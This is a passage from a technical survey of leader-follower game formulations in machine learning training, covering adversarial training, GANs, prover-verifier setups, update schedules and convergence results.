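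That is the right prediction for a defender that can reconsider every reply, but a released model's weights are fixed. This distinction doesn't matter if the model's and the user's objectives are exactly opposed and the model can learn each reply separately. Otherwise, a model trained as a leader might do better by refusing some prompts it would answer if it treated each prompt separately.

AdvGame (December 2025) trains an attacker and a defender as players in a non-cooperative game, meaning that they can't make binding agreements. The term doesn't specify which player commits first, and neither has a fixed strategy while both are learning. On release, the defender's weights stop changing while attackers continue to adapt, so the defender becomes the leader whether or not its training prepared it for that role. Engineers could use Anil and colleagues' test here too, freezing the trained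 defender and training new attackers against it, because a defender that does well only against its training partner may not be ready to lead.

### Data that someone has altered in advance

Sometimes the attacker clearly leads. For example, a person who publishes photographs may first alter them slightly so that a network trained on them learns little of use. Researchers call these images unlearnable examples. Game Unlearnable Example (2024) models this as a leader-follower game in which the person altering the data commits first and the network trains afterwards.

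Suppose a network sorts images into two classes. It can use the shape of the object, which gives the right label 90% of the time, or a faint mark that an attacker has added to match each label. The mark always gives the right label on the altered images, so ordinary training favours it. Clean images don't have the mark, so the network's accuracy on them falls to 50%, no better than guessing. The game is general-sum because the network is trained to do well on the altered images, while the attacker wants it to do badly on clean ones.

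The learner would be better off as the leader. If it committed to a procedure that removes such marks, and the attacker knew this, adding them would achieve nothing and the network could keep its 90%. But the attacker could then look for a different alteration, so the learner would need a procedure that still works when the attacker knows it.

### Whose strategy is fixed?

These cases suggest that the leader in a model of a real system should be the player whose strategy is fixed and observable while the other player adapts. A player does not lead merely because it speaks first, is stronger or is honest. In the photograph example, the data are fixed when the network trains, so the attacker leads. When attackers probe a released classifier, the classifier leads.

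The same two networks can switch between leading and following, and a theorem about one arrangement gives no guarantee about the other. If a company already has a verifier and uses it to train a new prover, the verifier is fixed while the prover learns what it accepts, and the relevant results are those of Anil and colleagues. If the company has already trained a prover and then builds a checker that can consult it as often as necessary, the prover is fixed, and the situation is closer to prover-estimator debate.

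The choice also depends on what attackers can observe. If a company keeps its classifier's weights secret and attackers can't learn much from its answers, simultaneous play may be the better model, even though the company has fixed its strategy first. If attackers can send thousands of queries and study the replies, they will gradually learn how the classifier behaves, and the company should plan as though it leads.

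The test identifies which player leads in a system, which may not be the player its designers want to lead. If a prover rewarded whenever the verifier accepts turns out to lead, the designers can freeze the verifier before training the prover, or change the reward so that a leading prover gains by being informative.

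## How practitioners fix the order of updates

Freezing one network while the other trains makes the frozen one the leader, but in most training runs neither network stays frozen for long. Engineers update both networks thousands of times in small steps, and choose how often each one steps, how far it moves and what its gradient takes into account. In game theory, a leader chooses its strategy with the other player's reply in mind, but papers often use the term for whichever network steps first. We can test whether a schedule makes one network a leader in the game-theoretic sense by comparing that network's updates with the gradient such a leader would follow.

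### What a leader's gradient contains

Let the leader choose $x$ to minimise its cost $f_1(x,y)$, and let the follower choose $y$ to minimise $f_2(x,y)$. If $r(x)$ is the follower's best response, the leader's cost is really $f_1(x, r(x))$. By the chain rule, the slope of this cost is

$$\frac{d}{dx} f_1(x,r(x)) = \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x} + r'(x)\,\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}.$$

The first term is the partial gradient, which is the slope if the follower stays where it is. The second term corrects for the change in the follower's response. To find $r'(x)$, we use the fact that the follower's own slope is zero at its best response, whatever $x$ is. Differentiating $\partial f_2/\partial y = 0$ along the curve $y = r(x)$ gives

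$$\frac{\partial^2 f_2}{\partial x\,\partial y} + \frac{\partial^2 f_2}{\partial y^2}\, r'(x) = 0 .$$

Solving for $r'(x)$ and substituting it gives the leader's total gradient:

$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x} \;-\; \frac{\partial^2 f_2/\partial x\,\partial y}{\partial^2 f_2/\partial y^2}\;\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial y}.$$

With many weights, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of the matrix of the follower's second derivatives.

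In 2019 Fiez and colleagues turned this formula into a training rule with two steps per round:

1. The leader steps down its total gradient, calculated at the follower's current weights.
2. The follower steps down its own partial gradient, with a larger step size.

The game $f(x,y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, in which the leader chooses $x$ to minimise $f$ and the follower chooses $y$ to maximise it, illustrates the correction. The leader's partial gradient is $-2x + 5y$ and the correction is $2.5\,(5x - 2y)$. Their sum is $10.5x$, the slope of the leader's objective once the follower has responded, $5.25x^2$. Because $y$ cancels, the leader moves straight towards the origin even if the follower is far from its best response. The cancellation is exact only because the objective is quadratic.

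Fiez and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments with GANs from 2019. The leader's update removed the cycling of simultaneous gradient steps, and it often reached a satisfactory solution quickly at learning rates that could make the simultaneous method cycle. The simultaneous method sometimes converged too, to points that were Stackelberg equilibria but not Nash equilibria, where both networks performed well. For a follower with a million weights, the matrix in the formula has $10^{12}$ entries, so engineers have to approximate the correction or justify leaving it out.

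### Why an inner loop can be enough

In a zero-sum game, the correction vanishes at an exact best response. The follower's cost has zero slope in $y$ there, and so does the leader's, because it is the negative of the follower's. Danskin's theorem generalizes this. Let $\phi(x) = \max_y f(x,y)$, where $f$ is smooth and $y$ ranges over a compact set that does not depend on $x$. If $x$ has a single best response $y^*$, the slope of $\phi$ at $x$ is $\partial f/\partial x$ at $(x, y^*)$.

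Standard adversarial training relies on this theorem. For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Start the change $\delta$ to each image at zero or at a random value.
2. Take several steps up the gradient of the loss in $\delta$, and after each step bring $\delta$ back within the budget $\varepsilon$.
3. Treat $\delta$ as a constant and take one step down the gradient of the loss in the classifier's weights.
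4. Discard $\delta$ and go on to the next batch.

If the loop in the second step finds the worst change to each image, the third step takes a gradient descent step on the worst-case loss. The classifier is then a leader, although the code never computes the correction term.

The theorem also helps explain why, in Balcan and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the classifier became less robust when it took more than one gradient step per attack. The first step follows the slope of the worst-case loss. That step changes the weights, so the second step trains the classifier against an attack that is no longer the worst case.

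The worst attack usually uses its whole budget. The follower's slope isn't zero there, because the attacker would go further if it could, but the correction still vanishes. For example, if the attacker can change a single pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ and the full change is best, it remains best after a slight change to the classifier, so $r'(x) = 0$.

Ties cause more trouble. In the pursuit game, where the pursuer minimises $(x-y)^2$, both ends are best responses for the evader when the pursuer is in the middle. The slope there is 1 if the inner loop returns 0 and −1 if it returns 1, so the pursuer steps away from its best position either way. On the next round the evader picks the other end and the pursuer steps back. The pursuer keeps moving back and forth around the middle unless its step size shrinks.

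### Stop-gradients in general-sum games

In code, engineers treat $\delta$ as a constant with a stop-gradient, an instruction to ignore how one quantity depends on another when computing a gradient. In a general-sum game, a stop-gradient on the follower's reply gives the leader the wrong gradient, even if the inner loop finds the follower's best reply exactly.

The earlier spam-filter example shows this. The filter minimises $-wx + w^2/2$ and the sender's best response is $x = 1-w$. Suppose the sender responds fully before every update of the filter. With a stop-gradient, the filter's slope is

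$$w - x = 2w - 1,$$

which is zero at $w = 1/2$. The total gradient adds $r'(w) = -1$ times the filter's slope in $x$, which is $-w$, and so comes to $3w - 1$. That is zero at $w = 1/3$, the leader's best commitment. So the sender has replied in full before every step, as in a leader-follower game, but training ends at the Nash equilibrium and the filter's cost is −1/8 instead of −1/6.

Small changes to a GAN's losses can have the same effect. If engineers penalise the discriminator's weights but leave that penalty out of the generator's loss, the discriminator's best response is no longer a point where the shared objective has zero gradient in those weights, so the correction doesn't vanish. A penalty on the generator's weights is harmless because it doesn't depend on the discriminator, and the correction still vanishes at a best response. In the popular non-saturating loss, the generator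 maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. This gives stronger gradients early in training, but the game is no longer zero-sum and the correction no longer vanishes.

Freezing a network doesn't add the missing term to the gradient either. Kirchner and colleagues froze each verifier before training the next prover, but the verifier had been trained only on earlier provers' solutions, so its gradient didn't include the next prover's adaptation to it. Training on many earlier provers may prepare a verifier for some of these adaptations. Their theorem describes the equilibrium but doesn't show that this procedure reaches it.

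### Taking turns is not commitment

Many training runs have no inner loop at all and use alternating updates, with one gradient step per player per turn.

When the players alternate updates, moving first does not make a player the leader, because each player responds to the other's latest weights and neither anticipates a response. If the second player started instead, the updates would follow the same order after that opening step.

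The simplest test is $f(x,y) = xy$, with $x$ minimising and $y$ maximising. A leader choosing $x$ would commit to 0, because the follower can exploit any other number. With simultaneous updates of step size $\eta$, the new values are $x - \eta y$ and $y + \eta x$, and the squared distance from the origin becomes

$$(x - \eta y)^2 + (y + \eta x)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

When both players in the game $\min_x \max_y xy$ take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, their squared distance from the equilibrium grows by the factor $1+\eta^2$ at every step, so training spirals outwards however small the steps are. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance itself is about 145 times as large after 1,000 steps.

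With alternating updates, $y$ responds to the new $x$, so

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x'.$$

Substituting these into $x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$ shows that this quantity never changes. For $\eta$ below 2, its level curves are ellipses around the origin, so training stays on one ellipse and neither diverges nor converges. With $\eta = 1$ and a start at $(1,0)$, training visits $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and returns to $(1,0)$ after six rounds. At $\eta = 2$ the level curves are no longer closed, and training can diverge.

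In the game $\sin(x+y)$, which has no pure equilibrium, alternating updates settle, but the starting point determines which player they favour. Let $s = x+y$. If both players use the same small step size $\eta$, one round changes $s$ by about $\eta^2 \sin s \cos s$, whichever player steps first. If $\sin s$ starts positive, it rises to 1, the result the maximiser gets by moving second. If $\sin s$ starts negative, it falls to −1, the result the minimiser gets by moving second. A schedule that made one player the leader would give the same result in both cases.

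### Faster convergence without a leader

Taking turns still has real advantages. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, compare the two orders on objectives that are strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$. They use three condition numbers. The first two, $\kappa_x$ and $\kappa_y$, divide a bound on each player's steepest curvature by a bound on its gentlest. The third, $\kappa_{xy}$, measures how strongly the players interact relative to their gentlest curvatures. Up to constants and a logarithm of the target accuracy, the number of steps needed is

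- $\kappa_x + \kappa_y + \kappa_{xy}^2$ for simultaneous updates,
- at most $\kappa_x + \kappa_y + \kappa_{xy}\,(\sqrt{\kappa_x} + \sqrt{\kappa_y})$ for alternating updates.

Lee and colleagues also construct a six-dimensional function on which no constant step sizes do better, so the simultaneous rate is exact. Alternation makes a large difference when the interaction is strong. But if $\kappa_{xy}$ is small compared with $\sqrt{\kappa_x}$ and $\sqrt{\kappa_y}$, the curvature terms dominate both formulas and the two orders are about equally fast.

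The objective $x^2/2 + 10xy - y^2/2$ has strong interaction, with $\kappa_x = \kappa_y = 1$ and $\kappa_{xy} = 10$. At a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates diverge, multiplying the squared distance from the origin by 1.81 at each step. Alternating updates with the same step size multiply it by 0.81 on average. The best step size for simultaneous updates is 1/101, which reduces the squared distance by only about 1% per step.

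These games have a unique pure Nash equilibrium and a duality gap of zero, so leading and following give the same result. The speed of alternating updates therefore comes from using newer information, not from commitment. Lee and colleagues extend this with Alex-GDA, in which each player computes its gradient at a point extrapolated beyond the current one. Alex-GDA needs only about $\kappa_x + \kappa_y + \kappa_{xy}$ steps, with no more gradient computations per step, and it also converges on objectives like $xy$.

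The order of updates can determine whether training converges. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies regret matching, a family of methods for solving games such as poker. For each move, a player keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by playing that move. It then plays the moves with positive totals in proportion to those totals. Alternating updates have long been standard in this field. Cepheus, which came close to solving a two-player form of limit Texas hold'em, and Libratus, which played the no-limit form at a superhuman level, both used them. But most of the theory covered only simultaneous updates.

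Nguyen and colleagues analyse a variant in which each player adds half of its latest round's figures to its totals as a forecast of the next round. They prove that with alternating updates, the players' current strategies converge to a single Nash equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. With simultaneous updates, the strategies may not converge, as in rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move added. The fourth move loses 4 to rock and 3 to each of the others, so its only effect is to disturb the players' equal starting probabilities. After one simultaneous update, both players give rock a probability of 40% and paper and scissors 30% each, and they never use the fourth move again. Their strategies remain identical and never settle. In the long run, the total the two players could gain by best-responding stays at about 0.58 or more. With alternating updates, the same rule and starting probabilities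 lead both players to converge to one third each for rock, paper and scissors.

This is strong evidence that turn-taking stabilises learning, because the game, the rule and the starting point are the same in both cases. The players converge to a Nash equilibrium of a game with no duality gap, so here too neither player needs to lead. The proof applies only to players who adjust probabilities directly, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

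### One player learns faster

A difference in learning speed does give the players different roles. Suppose the two players of $\sin(x+y)$ move continuously and the maximiser learns $\tau$ times as fast. Then $x$ changes at the rate $-\cos s$ and $y$ at the rate $\tau \cos s$, so their sum changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = (\tau - 1)\cos s .$$

If $\tau$ is above 1, almost every start leads to $\sin s = 1$, where the maximiser gets what it would get by moving second. If $\tau$ is below 1, almost every start leads to $\sin s = -1$. At $\tau = 1$ the sum stays constant while $x$ and $y$ keep drifting apart, unless they start where the slopes are zero. The faster player acts as the follower because it can adapt before the slower one has moved far.

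In the game $-x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, the origin is the leader's best choice but not a Nash equilibrium. With a follower that learns $\tau$ times as fast, the partial gradients give

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x - 5y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \tau\,(5x - 2y).$$

A linear system of two equations is stable exactly when the trace of its matrix is negative and the determinant is positive. Here the trace is $2 - 2\tau$ and the determinant is $21\tau$, so the origin is stable when $\tau > 1$. The players circle the origin when $\tau = 1$ and spiral away from it when $\tau < 1$. So if the follower updates fast enough, training converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium without a correction term in the leader's gradient.

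The maximiser can be made the leader in the same way. It has to lead in Schäfer and colleagues' example, $x^2 + 10xy + y^2$, and training converged when the minimiser's step size was nine times the maximiser's.

Jin and colleagues prove a general version for continuous time. It concerns strict local minimax points, where the leader loses by any small move once the follower has made a small reply. The theorem has two parts:

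- Every strict local minimax point is stable under GDA once $\tau$ is large enough.
- Any point that remains stable for arbitrarily large $\tau$ is either a strict local minimax point or a point where both slopes are zero and the follower's objective has no curvature in some direction.

The required $\tau$ depends on the game. If we replace $-x^2$ with $-ax^2$ in the example, the threshold becomes $\tau > a$. For any fixed $\tau$, we can choose $a > \tau$ and make the interaction between the players strong enough that the origin is still a local minimax point, but GDA will move away from it. The theorem also describes only the points where training can stop, so it doesn't rule out cycles. The exception for missing curvature is a large one, because many neural networks have flat directions.

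### How much faster is fast enough?

Engineers can speed up the follower by giving it a larger step size or more steps. Many GANs take several discriminator steps per generator step:

1. Take $k$ steps up the discriminator's gradient, starting from its current weights.
2. Take one step down the generator's partial gradient.
3. Repeat.

Jin and colleagues note that when the steps are small, taking $k$ discriminator steps per generator step is essentially the same as making the discriminator's step size $k$ times as large. The discriminator keeps its weights from round to round, so it only has to adjust to a slowly changing generator, whereas an attacker in adversarial training starts over on every batch.

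A ratio of learning rates of five, as in Farnia and Ozdaglar's ordinary runs, would be enough for the quadratic example, but the worst case needs a far larger one. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, studies games in which the leader's problem can have any smooth shape, but the follower's satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, so gradient ascent alone would solve the follower's problem. Let $\kappa$ be the limit on how fast the gradients can change, divided by the constant in the PL condition. Ha proves that the follower must learn faster than the leader by a factor of order $\kappa^2$, so if $\kappa$ is 100, the ratio must be of the order of 10,000. For any fixed ratio well below $\kappa^2$, there is a game in which GDA fails.

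In the counterexample, the leader's objective is a simple bowl once the follower has responded, and a leader that knew the slope of that bowl would go straight to the minimum. But when the follower updates too slowly, the players circle the minimum and never reach it, even with exact gradients. Ha built the game by extending Mourrat's idea to finite steps and proved that both simultaneous and alternating updates fail on it.

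A very large ratio is costly too. The leader then moves slowly, and noise in the follower's gradients causes errors that last longer. If noise in the follower's gradients pushes it off course, the leader drifts a little in response. The leader needs about $\rho/\kappa^2$ times as long to undo the drift as it took to build up, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the learning speeds. Even with the best fixed ratio, and step sizes that never increase, the number of steps needed to bring the slope of the leader's objective down to $\epsilon$ grows like

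$$\frac{\kappa^2}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{\kappa^4 \sigma^2}{\epsilon^4},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise. When noise dominates, doubling $\kappa$ multiplies the number of steps by 16. Both update orders have this same rate, so the advantage of alternation found by Lee and colleagues doesn't carry over to the worst case of this wider class.

Another method, called Smoothed-AGDA, needs only about $\kappa/\epsilon^2 + \kappa^2\sigma^2/\epsilon^4$ steps in the same class, ignoring logarithmic factors. The lower bound doesn't rule out improvement from step sizes that sometimes increase. These bounds describe the worst case, and an actual GAN may be much easier. But a GAN may also violate the PL condition, and then the theory gives no guarantee at any ratio.

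### Followers that stop early

Deep networks rarely reach an exact best response, so Danskin's theorem holds only approximately for them. The quadratic game shows how much this matters. When the leader is fixed at $x = 1$, the follower's best response is 2.5 and the true slope of the leader's objective is 10.5. Suppose the follower starts from zero every time and covers only part of the distance to 2.5. The leader can use a stop-gradient, or it can differentiate through the follower's steps to include the effect of its own weights on where the follower ends up.

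| Share of the distance covered | Slope with a stop-gradient | Slope through the follower's steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.75 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 4.25 | 7.375 |
| 90% | 9.25 | 10.375 |
| 100% | 10.5 | 10.5 |

If the follower misses its best response by a fraction $m$ of the distance, the error in the slope is $12.5\,m$ with a stop-gradient and $12.5\,m^2$ without one. Differentiating through the steps, without a stop-gradient, is therefore much more accurate when the follower is close to its best response. At $m = 0.1$, the stop-gradient gives the slope the wrong sign, so the leader moves away from its best choice, whereas differentiating through the steps moves it closer.

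Unrolled GANs use the second approach:

1. Copy the discriminator and train the copy for $k$ steps against the current generator.
2. Step down the gradient of the generator's loss against the copy, including the effect of the generator's weights on those $k$ steps.
3. Discard the copy and give the real discriminator one ordinary step.

The second step approximates the leader's correction term without inverting a matrix. In the quadratic game, the true value of $r'(x)$ is 2.5. With a step size of 0.1, unrolling one step gives an estimate of 0.5, five steps give 1.68 and twenty give 2.47. The generator behaves like a leader because it anticipates the discriminator's reply. However, it anticipates the reply after $k$ training steps from the current weights, and the discriminator actually takes only one of those steps before the generator moves again.

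Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, drop the assumption that the follower finds its best response. Since that can be intractable, they assume that the follower has a list of algorithms $\mathcal{A}_1, \dots, \mathcal{A}_k$, such as ten steps of gradient ascent from a random start. It runs all of them and keeps the best result. If the algorithms involve no randomness, the leader minimises

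$$g(x) = \max_{i}\; f(x, \mathcal{A}_i(x)),$$

and otherwise it minimises the average of this maximum over the random starts. It uses the total gradient, which in practice costs at most about twice as much as evaluating the objective.

In the game $0.2xy - \cos y$, if the list contains only an algorithm that climbs from a start near $\pi$, the leader makes the same mistake as before and moves away from 0. Adding an algorithm that starts near $-\pi$ lets the follower find the better reply, and the leader stays at 0. The quality of the leader's solution depends on which algorithms are in the list, and the theorem gives no guarantee against others.

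In return, Fiez and colleagues can prove that training makes almost steady progress, which rules out cycles even when the objective is neither convex nor concave. The number of steps needed to reach a slope of about $\epsilon$ grows no faster than $1/\epsilon^4$. Every algorithm in the list must respond smoothly to changes in $x$. Gradient ascent does, but in the worst case its sensitivity grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step can amplify a change by 10%, ten steps can amplify it by a factor of 2.6 and a hundred by almost 14,000. On MNIST, the gradients did not grow exponentially.

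The first test of the method used a GAN with one weight per network. All the real data are at 0, the generator outputs a single number $\theta$, and ordinary GDA cycles with either update order. The discriminator instead restarted near zero and took ten steps before each generator update. When the generator differentiated through those steps, $\theta$ moved steadily to 0. When a stop-gradient prevented this, $\theta$ still reached 0, but more slowly. For small $\theta$, and ignoring the random start, the discriminator's weight reaches about $0.05\,\theta$, which gives the generator a slope of $0.025\,\theta$ with a stop-gradient and $0.05\,\theta$ without one. So most of the improvement comes from restarting the discriminator, and differentiating through its steps about doubles the speed.

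The method found all the clusters in each of ten runs on data from eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle, a standard test that ordinary GAN training can fail. The networks had only 32 units per layer. Fiez and colleagues left larger GANs to later work, and restarting a large discriminator before every generator step would take a lot of computation.

They also compared total and partial gradients in adversarial training on MNIST, with ten attack steps per update and five runs of each method. Both made the classifier much more robust than ordinary training did, and the total gradient gave better accuracy under attack than the partial gradient that standard adversarial training uses. This agrees with the quadratic example, because ten steps leave the attack short of its best response. However, they left out the projection that brings each attack back within a fixed budget, because it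 is not smooth. Only the number and size of the steps limited how far an attack could change an image, and the test attacks were of the same kind. The experiment therefore shows a benefit against attackers similar to the one used in training, but does not show whether the benefit would hold with the usual fixed-budget attacker.
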